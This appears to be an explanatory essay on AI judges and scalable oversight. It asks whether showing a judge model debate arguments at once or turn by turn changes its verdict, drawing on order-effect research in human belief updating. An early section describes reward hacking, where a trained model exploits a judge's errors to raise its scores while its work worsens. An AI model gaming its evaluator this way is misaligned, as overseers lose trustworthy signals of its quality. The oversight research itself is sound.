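# Showing an AI judge competing claims all at once or turn by turn

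## What has to be decided when a judge hears two sides

An AI judge is a language model that reads competing claims, or competing answers to a question, and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use AI judges to compare chatbots, check other models' work and supply the reward in training. The judge often has to weigh an argument that an answer is right against an argument that it is wrong. Whoever builds the system has to decide whether to show the judge both arguments at once or one after the other. That decision can change the verdict even when the wording of both arguments stays the same.

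### Why models do the judging

The simplest reason to use an AI judge is to save people time. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that people supervise AI systems by judging debates between them. They expected that people would not have time to judge every debate, so they suggested training models to predict the human verdict. Since judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one, the predictor could be weaker than the debaters and learn from less data.

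Researchers use models in place of people for the same reason. The human study in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) took more than a thousand hours of annotators' time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as judges, so it could cover nine tasks with about five million model calls.

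Training adds to the demand for AI judges. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model writes an answer, a judge model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. An AI judge can score work that has no answer key, such as a summary of a long document, and engineers do not have to build a new reward function for each task. The danger is reward hacking, where the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its scores rise while its work gets worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened on mathematics problems when the judge saw only the solution. When the judge also saw a critic's objections, reward hacking began much later.

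### What the judge sees in debate, critique and reward modelling

In a debate, two models argue before a judge. In the basic zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues described, both debaters receive a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge sees the question, both answers and all the statements, and picks a winner. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, a baseline that goes back to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it, with no opponent.

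In critique, one model writes a complete solution and a critic then assesses it. The judge sees the task, the solution, the critique and, in longer versions, a rebuttal. The critic doesn't have to argue against the solution. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another that told it to present the strongest evidence against any solution it read. With both prompts, the models reasoned in private first, and the judge saw only what they then presented.

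A reward model scores an answer without hearing arguments about it. Developers typically train it on raters' choices between pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry model (*Many Voices, One Reward*, 2026). In that model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), where r(A) and r(B) are the answers' scores. The finished reward model can score a single answer, even though its training data comes from comparisons. Developers can also prompt an ordinary language model to score one answer or compare two. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) has a pointwise prompt, which asks for a whole number from 0 to 9 for a single answer, and a pairwise prompt, which puts two answers in one input. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) points out that pairwise verdicts are harder to use directly as training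 rewards because they rank answers against each other without giving either its own score. Pointwise scoring shows the judge only one answer at a time, so developers don't have to decide which answer it reads first.

### Four choices behind two words

Researchers call debates "sequential" or "simultaneous", but these labels combine four decisions that a designer can make separately. A small example helps distinguish them. A programmer asks for a function that returns the average of a list of numbers, or zero if the list is empty. A model writes a function that adds up the numbers and divides by how many there are. One debater, Alice, claims that the code is correct. Another, Bob, correctly replies that it fails on an empty list because it divides by zero. The judge has to work out which of them is right.

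The designer must decide what each debater sees before writing. With simultaneous turns, Alice and Bob each write without seeing the other's argument from that round. Bob may mention the empty list or argue a point that Alice would have conceded. With sequential turns, Bob first reads Alice's claim that the function handles every list and can respond to it directly. Alice can reply to him only if there is another round.

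In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues had the debaters take turns, and they recognised that this could favour one side. In a small experiment, they showed two players an image of a handwritten digit and hid it from the judge, an image classifier. The players took turns revealing single pixels, six in all. When the liar did not have to commit to a particular false digit, the honest player won 67.4% of games moving first and 81.5% moving second. When the liar had to commit at the start, the figures were 87.4% and 90.4%. The judge received the revealed pixels as one picture, with no record of who had revealed which or when, so the gap came from the order of play rather than the order in which the judge saw the pixels. Irving and colleagues suggested three remedies: let both sides move at once, play the debate twice with the roles exchanged, or give the disadvantaged side extra points,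 as in the board game Go. They warned that simultaneous moves might make the game noisier or harder to learn.

How the judge receives the text is a separate decision from when the debaters write it. In side-by-side presentation, the judge gets the code, Alice's claim and Bob's reply in one input, before it has answered. In turn-by-turn presentation, it gets Alice's claim in one message and Bob's reply in the next. Even if Bob reads Alice's claim before writing his reply, the judge can still get both texts at once. The judges in Kenton and colleagues (2024) read a finished transcript whether the debaters wrote in turn or simultaneously. The usual labels, "sequential" and "simultaneous", don't make this distinction clear. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 debate designs and classed 42.4% as sequential and 47.0% as simultaneous, but these categories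 describe when the debating models write, and only 38.4% of the designs had a judge.

Whoever sets up the debate must also decide when the judge gives its verdict. A judge that gives a step-by-step response might put the chance that the code is correct at 80% after Alice speaks and at 10% after Bob does. A judge that gives an end-of-sequence response states one figure, after both have spoken. Irving and colleagues recommended polling the judge during a debate to test whether the debate is converging, because a judge whose estimate still changes sharply with every late statement has not reached a stable view. But polling may also affect the judge's later estimates, since a model's early figure stays in the conversation and the model reads it again before giving the next one.

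Last, the judge may have given one of the answers itself. If it had told the programmer that the code was correct before Bob replied, Bob would be disputing the judge's own statement. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested this situation using a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and a conflicting answer, with reasoning, from another model. In one condition, the conflicting answer came as a user's follow-up to the model's own reply. In the other, the same model received the question and both answers in a single turn and chose the more accurate one. Seven of the eight models adopted the conflicting answer more often when it came as a follow-up. But the conditions differed in the number of inputs, the place of the model's own answer and the framing as a user's objection, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

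A judge that has read the code may lean one way before either debater speaks, even if it has said nothing itself. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured the probability a model gave each possible answer before it received any outside message, and found that the model more readily accepted answers it already favoured.

Published protocols combine the four choices in quite different ways:

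| Protocol | What the writer of the reply has seen | How the judge receives the text | When the judge answers | Has the judge already answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic debate, Irving and colleagues | All earlier statements | The whole debate | Once, at the end | No |
| Debate, Khan and colleagues | Earlier rounds only | The whole transcript | Once, at the end | No |
| Interactive debate, Khan and colleagues | Earlier rounds and the judge's remarks | Round by round | At the end, with remarks between rounds | No |
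| Solution and critique, Kenton and colleagues (2026) | The full solution | Everything in one input | Once, at the end | No |
| Follow-up challenge, Kim and Khashabi | The question only | Separate messages | Before and after the challenge | Yes |

In the main version of the follow-up challenge, the challenger's text came from a model that had answered the question independently, even though the protocol looks like the most sequential arrangement. Comparing it with an ordinary debate would mean changing every column at once.

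### When order should make no difference

An order effect is a change in the verdict caused only by reordering the same material. To detect one, researchers need a standard for what the judge should have done. The usual standard is that order should not matter. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) states this formally as a requirement that, for a given question and set of text segments, the model's performance stay the same in whatever order the segments appear. In the code example, the judge should reach the same verdict whether it reads "the code is correct" or "it fails on an empty list" first.

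Probability theory explains why. Suppose the judge starts at even odds that the code is correct. It estimates that Alice's explanation is twice as likely to appear if the code is correct as if it is broken, which multiplies the odds by 2. It estimates that Bob's counterexample is ten times as likely if the code is broken, which divides the odds by 10. The odds end at 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%, whichever text the judge reads first. If the texts overlap, say because both rely on the same test run, the judge should discount whichever it reads later, and the final odds are still the same in either order. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* contrasts this arithmetic, where order makes no difference, with the human mind, which is strongly sensitive to order.

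Language models depart from the standard too. In the rule that Kawada and Kellis fitted, each new message multiplies the model's existing log-odds by a factor *w* and then adds its own push. An ideal reasoner has *w* = 1, but the values measured on arithmetic problems ran from 0.20 to 0.65. Suppose *w* = 0.5 and the judge has no initial leaning. Alice argues that the code is correct and Bob argues that it isn't, each in a message worth 2 units of log-odds. The judge then sides with whoever goes second. If Alice goes first, it ends at −1, or a 27% chance that the code is correct. If Bob goes first, it ends at +1, or 73%.

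The standard assumes that the content stays fixed, but when one speaker answers another, the content depends on the order. If Bob speaks after Alice, he can write that her claim about "every list" overlooks the empty one. If he speaks first, he has no claim to attack and writes something else. Reversing the finished texts doesn't help either, because the judge would then read the reply before the claim it answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, met this problem when they ran both simultaneous and sequential debates. They could swap the arguments of a simultaneous round and have the judge read them again, but in sequential debates they could only produce a new debate by alternating which model opened.

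Two teams reported judging debates "in both orders" but ran different tests. Khan and colleagues kept each debate and swapped the debaters' places in the transcript, which isolates the effect of reading order. Kenton and colleagues (2024) generated new debates for the reversed order, so a difference between their results for the two orders may come from the reading order, the new arguments or both.

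A judge can be right to change its mind after a reply. Bob's reply is true of the code as written, so a judge that changes its verdict from "correct" to "incorrect" has improved. If the function began with a line returning zero for an empty list, the same reply would be false and the same change would be a mistake. Counting how often replies change the verdict therefore measures only their influence, and measuring accuracy requires both cases where the reply is true and cases where it is false.

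When a judge receives both texts in one input, one of them still has to come first. In the transcripts of Kenton and colleagues (2024), Alice's argument always appeared above Bob's, even when the two had written simultaneously. Most current language models also process text in one direction. *RoToR* (2025) traces their sensitivity to order to the encoding that marks each word's position and to causal attention, which lets the model draw only on earlier text as it processes each word. In the code example, the model can therefore draw on Alice's claim when it processes Bob's reply, but not the reverse.

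Order effects can be measured within a single input. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a test with ten short items, one containing evidence and the rest neutral padding. The experimenters moved the evidence between the first, fourth, seventh and tenth places and kept the padding in the same order. In four of the model set-ups they tested, the evidence shifted the stated belief more when it came first, the opposite of the advantage for later messages that Kawada and Kellis predicted. Showing both sides at once prevents a judge from answering one side before hearing the other, but it still allows position bias, a judge's preference for an answer because of its place in the input. A designer cannot assume in advance which place the judge will prefer.

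## Predicting order effects from research on people

Psychologists have studied order effects in jurors, auditors and students. Many of their experiments test the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). The model is a formula for how a person's belief changes as evidence comes in. Hogarth and Einhorn used it to predict when earlier evidence would count for more and when later evidence would. Their predictions depend partly on when the person has to answer, which the designer of an AI judge can also control.

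### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn assumed that people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new item of evidence:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k [s(x_k) − R]

S_k is the person's belief in a hypothesis after the k-th item, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and S_(k−1) is the belief just before it. s(x_k) is the value the person gives the item, x_k, and R is the reference point the person compares that value with. The weight w_k, between 0 and 1, sets how far the belief moves.

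The formula has two forms, which use different reference points, R. In the evaluation form, the person asks whether an item counts for or against the hypothesis. R is 0 and s(x_k) runs from −1 to +1, so a favourable item can never lower belief. In the estimation form, the person treats each item as an estimate of the answer, between 0 and 1, and moves their belief towards it. R is the current belief, so a mildly favourable item worth 0.6 lowers a belief of 0.8. A judge is evaluating when it decides whether code is correct, and estimating when it combines several reviewers' marks into one overall mark.

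The weight, w_k, depends on the current belief, S_(k−1). For an item below the reference point, w_k = α × S_(k−1). For an item above it, w_k = β × (1 − S_(k−1)). The constants α and β, also between 0 and 1, are the person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence. Hogarth and Einhorn called this a contrast effect. The larger the current belief, the more negative information reduces it and the less positive information adds (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

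In the dispute over the averaging function, Alice argues that the code is correct and Bob argues that it fails on an empty list. Suppose the judge's belief that the code is correct starts at 0.5, α and β are both 1, Alice's argument is worth +0.6 and Bob's is worth −0.6. If the judge reads Alice first, her argument gets a weight of 0.5 and raises belief by 0.3, to 0.8. Bob's argument then gets a weight of 0.8 and lowers belief by 0.48, to 0.32, so the judge rejects the code. If the judge reads Bob first, belief drops to 0.2. Alice's argument then gets a weight of 0.8 and raises belief to 0.68, so the judge accepts the code.

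A Bayesian, by comparison, might think Alice's argument is four times as likely if the code is correct as if it is broken, and Bob's is four times as likely if the code is broken as if it is correct. The Bayesian would multiply the odds that the code is correct by 4 and by 1/4, which leaves them unchanged.

| Reasoner and order | Start | After the first argument | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
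| Belief adjustment, Alice first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Belief adjustment, Bob first | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Bayesian, Alice first | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bayesian, Bob first | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two reasoners agree after the first argument and differ only because of the second, which they consider after the first has already shifted their belief toward one side.

In the evaluation form, a favourable item of strength p multiplies the remaining doubt, 1 − S, by (1 − βp), and an unfavourable item of strength n multiplies the belief, S, by (1 − αn). Two favourable items therefore give the same result in either order, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. With one item of each kind, the final beliefs in the two orders differ by α × β × n × p, which is 0.36 in the example. This difference doesn't depend on the starting belief, so according to the model, choosing a judge with no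 initial leaning would not shrink the order effect.

All of this describes a person who updates after each item. For a person who waits until the end, Hogarth and Einhorn wrote

S_k = S_0 + w_k [s(x_1, …, x_k) − R]

where s(x_1, …, x_k) is the combined value of all the items, for instance a weighted average. There is now only one adjustment. If the judge weights Alice and Bob equally, their arguments cancel and belief stays at 0.5. If it gives two-thirds of the weight to whichever argument it read first, the combined value is +0.2 with Alice first and −0.2 with Bob first, and the judge ends at 0.6 or 0.4. That is a primacy effect. Primacy can also arise when the person has no earlier opinion, because the first item then serves as the starting belief and all the later ones share a single adjustment.

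### What the model predicts

Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions for mixed evidence, where some items favour the hypothesis and others count against it, are as follows.

| Task and series | One response at the end | A response after every item |
|---|---|---|
| Simple items, short series | Primacy | Recency |
| Complex items, short series | Recency | Recency |
| Long series, simple or complex | A pull towards primacy | A pull towards primacy |

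They counted a series of up to 12 items as short and one of 17 or more as long. A simple item might be one adjective or one number. A complex item takes more reading or concerns an unfamiliar subject.

The contrast effect produces the recency in the right-hand column. Recency also appears in complex tasks with a single final response because, on their account, people find it hard to hold a lot of material in memory, so they update as they go even when nobody has asked them to. In a long series, people grow less sensitive to new items (α and β fall), so the early evidence remains influential.

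A debate of a few rounds is a short series of complex items, so Hogarth and Einhorn would expect recency whether the judge answers once at the end or after every speech. But their explanation for recency when the judge answers only at the end depends on the limits of human memory, and a language model with the whole transcript in its input can still draw on the first speech when it answers.

### Tests with conflicting evidence

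The central prediction of recency when evidence conflicts has held up in several groups. Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, tested it both between people and within the same person. They found recency with inconsistent evidence, and more of it when the two items differed more in value. The effect persisted even after they trained participants to understand the task and assess the items, which suggests that explaining the task better is unlikely to remove an order effect.

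Professional experience hasn't reliably protected people either. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) reports the effect in auditors, who routinely revise their beliefs about a company's accounts as evidence arrives. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts gave tax advisers information about ambiguous tax treatments in different orders and also varied what the client wanted. Experienced advisers were affected by the order but not by the client's preference, while inexperienced advisers were affected by the preference but not by the order. Experience seems to have removed one bias and left the advisers open to another, so an AI judge's resistance to pressure is poor evidence that it will resist order effects.

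One finding by Tubbs and colleagues did not fit the theory. The size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart the two items were in value, whether or not they pointed the same way. Under the evaluation form of the theory, two favourable items should produce no order effect, however unequal they are.

A different explanation of recency fits this result better. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes people who watch coloured beads come out of a hidden box and estimate which box it is. In its model, some people give too little weight to their earlier beliefs. Each time they update, they keep only a fraction ω of their existing log-odds before adding the new item, as in the rule that Kawada and Kellis fitted to language models. Two items worth x₁ and x₂ add ωx₁ + x₂ to what remains of the starting belief in one order and ωx₂ + x₁ in the other,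 so the gap is (1 − ω)(x₂ − x₁). The gap grows with the difference between the items and doesn't depend on whether they agree, which is the pattern that Tubbs and colleagues observed. Giving too much or too little weight to new evidence produces no order effect if the person keeps the whole of the earlier belief.

If the contrast effect explains the order effect, a designer needs to check order only where the arguments conflict. If the judge is discounting its earlier belief, the verdict could also depend on which of two critics speaks last when both attack the same solution, so order needs checking there too.

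### Answering once or after every item

Psychologists had noticed that response mode matters before Hogarth and Einhorn wrote. *Number averaging behavior*, an early study of how people combine a series of items, cites a conclusion by Hendrick and Costantini that primacy generally appears only when people give one evaluation after the whole set. Other response requirements produced either recency or no effect. Mita and Almilia (2019) compared the two modes directly in *Examining belief-adjustment model and investors overconfidence on investment decision making*, with accounting and management students in Surabaya acting as investors. Students who saw good and bad news step by step showed recency in both orders, while those in the end-of-sequence condition showed no order effect.

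Criminal trials are the closest human parallel to an AI judge hearing two sides. Legal systems differ on who speaks last. In English criminal trials the defendant may make final representations before the verdict, while in US federal trials the prosecution gets a rebuttal after the defence has closed. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) note that earlier experiments on legal judgment had found both primacy and recency effects, and they suspected that this was partly due to differences in response mode.

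They wrote a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of murdering her two baby sons, with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. In their first study, 159 people read the two sets in one order or the other and estimated the probability of guilt. Among the 81 who gave an estimate after every item, the average final estimate was 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence came last. Their verdicts also shifted with the order.

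The other 78 people read each side's four items together and responded after each set. Neither their final estimates nor their verdicts showed a significant order effect. Qiao and Lagnado called this the end-of-sequence condition, although participants also gave an estimate halfway through. That estimate makes the result harder to explain with the belief-adjustment model. If people treated each side's case as one large item, they were updating step by step with two items, and the model predicts recency in that case.

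A second study, with 93 people, mixed the two modes. Participants judged the first side's evidence item by item and then read the second side's evidence all at once. The average final estimate was 60.7% when the prosecution came last and 55.4% when the defence did. This difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the direction of a recency effect, and with fewer than fifty people in each order, the study could easily have missed a modest one. The difference is still much smaller than the 19 points in the step-by-step group. Judging the earlier evidence step by step was not enough to produce a large order effect without also going through the last side's case item by item, as the step-by-step group had done.

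Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. From those answers and each person's previous estimate, they calculated what a Bayesian's next estimate would have been. In the step-by-step group, participants' estimates did not differ significantly from the Bayesian ones at any single stage. Yet the same group showed the order effect, even though order makes no difference to a Bayesian. People may have judged an item's strength differently depending on its place in the sequence. Small deviations at each stage could also have added up. Checking each of an AI judge's updates for consistency therefore won't necessarily reveal an order effect in the final verdict.

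The group that read each side's evidence together departed from the Bayesian figure only when the defence came last. They then put the probability of guilt at 0.50, although their own answers implied 0.63. In the second study, they put it at 0.55 when their answers implied 0.70. So people can show no significant order effect and still give one side's case more weight than they say its parts deserve.

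### The rival account: building a story

In Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, jurors work out how the events caused one another and assemble them into a narrative that covers the evidence. They then judge by how coherent the narrative is, rather than by keeping a running number. According to Qiao and Lagnado, this model gives little reason to expect an effect from which side went first, because an item's place in the story depends on its causal links with other items, not on when the juror heard it.

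In the code dispute, a judge that updates a number raises it after reading Alice's text and lowers it after reading Bob's. A judge that looks for a coherent account might notice that both describe the same function, which works for every list except the empty one. This explains why Alice's examples pass and Bob's fails. The judge would reach that account whichever text came first, provided it had read both before settling on an answer.

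Order can still matter under the story model. Pennington and Hastie found that jurors reached different decisions when the evidence followed the order of events than when it was arranged by legal issue, which broke up the narrative. The important variable there is how easily the juror can connect the items, and swapping the prosecution's block with the defence's doesn't change the order within either block. For AI debate, this suggests that splitting two arguments into alternating fragments could do harm that swapping two whole arguments would not reveal.

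Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who answer after each item follow something like the belief-adjustment model, while people who take in a whole body of evidence build a story. Their results fit this, but they did not design the experiments to decide between the two theories, and they did not record what stories people had in mind. A person who simply averages the items should also show no order effect.

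Research with air-defence crews offers a more specific prediction. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* reports that experienced crews of officers in a Patriot missile simulator interpreted the same information differently when it came in a different order, and so reached different conclusions. They showed recency effects when they could not explain away the latest information and primacy effects when they could. Similarly, a judge that has accepted Alice's claim might dismiss Bob's objection on the ground that nobody would pass the function an empty list. If the programmer's request explicitly mentions empty lists, the judge can't dismiss the objection that way, and it should prevail. This difference depends on the content of the arguments, which length and complexity, the variables in Hogarth and Einhorn's table, don't capture.

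### Showing the evidence together

Most of these experiments varied the order or the response mode. Two, by overlapping groups of psychologists, give more evidence about presentation and are easy to confuse.

*Time for an Update* (Schreiner, Quevedo Pütter and Rebholz, 2024) showed 297 people invented findings about 20 psychological hypotheses, such as the idea that hungry people are more cooperative. For each hypothesis, participants gave their belief, saw between 4 and 12 study outcomes as ticks and crosses along an arrow, and then gave their belief again. Although all the outcomes appeared on one screen, final beliefs were 1.65 percentage points higher when the most recent study supported the hypothesis than when it contradicted it. This small recency effect is the opposite of what the belief-adjustment model predicts, which is primacy for a short series of simple items with one final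 response. The effect may not be a bias, though, because the arrow showed which study was newest, and participants could reasonably have supposed that later researchers had learned from earlier ones.

That experiment had no sequential condition. Schreiner, Rebholz and colleagues (2026) later made the comparison in *Effects of Scientific Evidence Presentation Formats Point to a Memory-Sampling Mechanism*, varying both the format and the order of study outcomes with 930 US residents. People changed their beliefs more when they saw the outcomes together than when they saw them one after another. Participants stated their beliefs before seeing the outcomes and again afterwards, so the difference can't come from one group having stated more beliefs. The conference abstract gives the direction of the difference but not its size.

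Schreiner and colleagues infer from these results that people store individual outcomes in memory, then retrieve and combine them when asked for a judgment. If so, people don't continuously update a belief like the one S_(k−1) represents. A judge with all the evidence in front of it would then have less to retrieve and forget, which might explain the larger change.

A larger change is not necessarily an improvement. Schreiner and colleagues (2024) note that nobody knows whether their hypotheses are true, so their data can't show whose beliefs were more accurate. The later experiment has the same limitation because its outcomes were fictitious, and so does the criminal case. Researchers can measure accuracy in identity-parade studies that stage the crime, and in debates where human judges decide questions with an answer key.

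### Where the model fails

The belief-adjustment model represents everything a person has learned so far as one number, S_(k−1). Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tested that assumption. Participants guessed which of two states was true from four signals, each correct 60% or 80% of the time, and stated their belief after each signal. In a separate task, the experimenter gave the same people a starting probability, which they updated after a single signal. If the assumption holds, a person who reached 70% through earlier signals should respond to the next signal exactly as if the experimenter had supplied the 70%.

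Most people's beliefs were more extreme in the sequence of signals than in the matched single updates, by as much as 15 percentage points. Sarnoff suggests that people consider the signals as a set, which agrees with the memory account of Schreiner and colleagues. If AI judges resemble people in this respect, then when a protocol passes a running probability from one judge to another in place of the evidence, the second judge won't treat the number as the first one did.

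Sarnoff also found that only a quarter to a third of participants showed order effects, although everyone answered step by step. These participants overreacted to a final signal that conflicted with the earlier ones, and their beliefs ended 25 to 57 points lower than when the conflicting signal had come sooner. They often ended up favouring one state when the signals as a whole favoured the other. Fitting Hogarth and Einhorn's formula with a single α and β for the whole group would make this look like a moderate effect in everybody. Similarly, a designer who looks only at an average across AI judges' verdicts could miss a few cases in which the verdict reverses.

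An unfavourable item can also raise belief, which the evaluation form rules out. *When negative evidence increases confidence* (McKenzie, Lee and Chen, 2002) studied how people's confidence changed after they heard two sides of a dispute. Listeners may compare an objection with the one they expected, and take a weak objection as a sign that there is no better one. The formula can allow for this if the reference point is the expected strength of the objection instead of 0, but researchers then have to find out what the judge expected. In AI debate, a weak critique might leave the judge more confident in a wrong answer than no critique would have.

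Hogarth and Einhorn expected judgments of long series to tend towards primacy, but in experiments where people read forty company announcements, the later announcements counted for more. This recency effect was stronger when the announcements came one at a time than when they came together.

Finally, the model is hard to refute because it is so flexible. Its predictions depend on whether people are evaluating or estimating and on whether they update as they go, and an experimenter often can't observe either. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* tries to apply the model to a game in which players inflate balloons and risk bursting them, but acknowledges that players may have both evaluated and estimated, and may have updated at each step, waited until the end or switched between the two. A researcher can therefore use the model to explain either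 primacy or recency after seeing the result. For a fair test, the researcher has to fix the response mode and state the predicted direction beforehand.

### Applying it to a judging protocol

The research most clearly supports asking an AI judge for one verdict, after it has read both sides. Both the theory and the experiments link step-by-step responses to recency when the evidence conflicts, and people who answered after taking in more of the evidence usually showed less recency or none. If a designer needs interim figures, perhaps to see whether a debate is converging, the criminal-case study suggests asking after each side's complete case rather than after every point. But that study was of people, and language models' beliefs may change differently as evidence arrives.

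The formula has no term for presentation, so it offers little help in deciding how to show the judge the text. The human evidence gives some support to presenting both arguments together, since the investors who read their announcements that way showed less recency. Schreiner and colleagues found that this also increased belief change, so a designer who does it should expect the judge's beliefs to shift more in response to bad evidence as well as good.

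The formula takes the strength of each argument as an input, but that strength depends on what the debater sees before writing. Suppose Bob reads Alice's claim before he writes, and his objection strengthens from −0.6 to −0.9 because it now answers her directly. A judge who reads Alice first then ends at 0.08 instead of 0.32. Reading order doesn't cause this drop, since Bob comes second in both cases. But his stronger objection also widens the predicted gap between the two reading orders, from 0.36 to 0.54. The formula has no term for the truth, so it can't predict accuracy.

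Under the contrast effect, a judge that has just declared itself 90% sure of an answer should lower its confidence more in response to an objection than an undecided judge would. An objection worth −0.6 lowers a belief of 0.9 by 0.54, but a belief of 0.5 by only 0.3. Common sense suggests the opposite, that people who have committed themselves resist changing their minds. Schreiner and colleagues (2024) found some support for this, since participants who considered themselves more expert on a topic gave the evidence less weight. But self-rated expertise was only weakly related to how extreme a person's belief was, with a correlation of 0.16, and the formula includes the strength of the belief but not self-rated expertise.

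## Deciding whether debaters write together or in turn

Whether debaters write simultaneously or in turn affects what the judge reads and whether one side gets an extra reply. The main experiments on speaking order seem to contradict one another. One found no effect on accuracy, one found an advantage for the second speaker, and two found an advantage for the first.

### Which arguments go unanswered

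In a three-round debate about the averaging function, Alice defends the code and Bob attacks it. If they write simultaneously, they first reply to each other in the second round, and their third-round arguments go unanswered.

With sequential turns, Bob can reply from the first round, and his third argument closes the debate.

| Argument | Who can answer it, with simultaneous turns | Who can answer it, with sequential turns |
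|---|---|---|
| Alice, round 1 | Bob, in round 2 | Bob, in round 1 |
| Bob, round 1 | Alice, in round 2 | Alice, in round 2 |
| Alice, round 2 | Bob, in round 3 | Bob, in round 2 |
| Bob, round 2 | Alice, in round 3 | Alice, in round 3 |
| Alice, round 3 | Nobody | Bob, in round 3 |
| Bob, round 3 | Nobody | Nobody |

In a three-round debate, debaters who write simultaneously can each answer two of the other's arguments. If they take turns instead, Alice, who writes first, can still answer two, but Bob can answer three. In a debate of *n* rounds, each debater gets *n* − 1 replies when they write simultaneously, and taking turns gives the second debater one more. This imbalance matters most in short debates. In a single sequential round, Bob can answer Alice's whole case and she can't answer his, whereas over ten rounds he gets ten replies to her nine.

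Carro and colleagues (2025) identify two possible advantages for the debater who goes second: an extra chance to attack, and a last argument that the opponent has no chance to refute. Suppose Bob falsely claims in his last argument that the function also fails on negative numbers. Alice could disprove this with a single test, but she has no turn left. If Bob instead uses his last argument to explain the empty-list failure more clearly, the last word helps the judge. Having the last word therefore helps whichever side has it, but it improves accuracy only when that side is right.

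Simultaneous turns give both debaters this advantage rather than removing it. Alice could also put a false claim in her third argument, and the judge would then have two unanswered texts to assess instead of one. A designer can limit this problem by barring new evidence from the final round, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. A designer could also give Alice a fourth argument at the end of a sequential debate. Both debaters would then have three replies, but Alice would have the last word.

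Simultaneous turns are also quicker, because the two models can write at the same time. Three rounds take three steps instead of six.

In return, sequential turns should make the debaters engage more directly with each other, but the evidence for this is thin. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, had three models discuss 20 economic events. In one condition, each model saw only what the others had already written in the same round. In another, it saw only the previous round. Turns that named another model alongside a word such as "agree" or "challenge" were 3.8 percentage points more common in the first condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. This measure is crude, since a model can rebut a claim without naming whoever made it.

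### Reordering the arguments for the judge

When debaters write simultaneously, a researcher can keep all six texts unchanged, swap the order of the two in each round, and ask the judge for a new verdict. The rounds have to stay in order because later arguments reply to earlier ones. If the verdict changes by more than it would if the judge reread the texts in their original order, the reading order caused the change.

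When debaters argue in turn, the judge can't be shown Bob's arguments first, because his replies would come before the arguments they answer. Carro and colleagues (2025) therefore had the other model open a second debate. This seems a reasonable substitute, but it can leave the two sides of the question unbalanced. The table shows the four debates that two models, X and Y, could have about the code.

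| Debate | Opens | Speaks second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, arguing "correct" | Y, arguing "incorrect" |
| 2 | Y, arguing "correct" | X, arguing "incorrect" |
| 3 | X, arguing "incorrect" | Y, arguing "correct" |
| 4 | Y, arguing "incorrect" | X, arguing "correct" |

If a researcher runs only debates 1 and 2, each model opens once and argues each side once, but the "correct" side opens both times. If the code does fail on an empty list and the judge can see that, the second speaker will win both debates even if order makes no difference. Each model argues each side in each position only if the researcher runs all four debates.

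### No difference in average accuracy

Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared simultaneous and sequential turns as a check on their main results, using models that are now well out of date. The debaters wrote one draft per turn in this check, whereas in the main experiments they wrote four and submitted the most persuasive. The judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two turn styles, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that any advantage from going second was unimportant.

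Average accuracy is a poor way to detect that advantage, however. The team put the correct answer in first or second place at random, so a bias towards the second debater would have helped the judge about half the time and misled it the other half. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time with simultaneous turns. With sequential turns, it might be right 85% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 65% when the honest debater speaks first, and its average would still be 75%. That might satisfy a designer who cares only about the average, but not one who uses each verdict as a training reward, because the reward would depend partly on who spoke last.

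Another of their checks found that cutting debates from three rounds to one also made no significant difference to accuracy. In a one-round simultaneous debate, neither side answers the other. If that check used simultaneous turns, as the main experiments did, then removing every reply did not measurably reduce the judges' accuracy, and one extra reply was unlikely to improve it measurably. The turn style may have made no difference because these judges were getting little out of the replies.

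### Did the second debater win because of its position?

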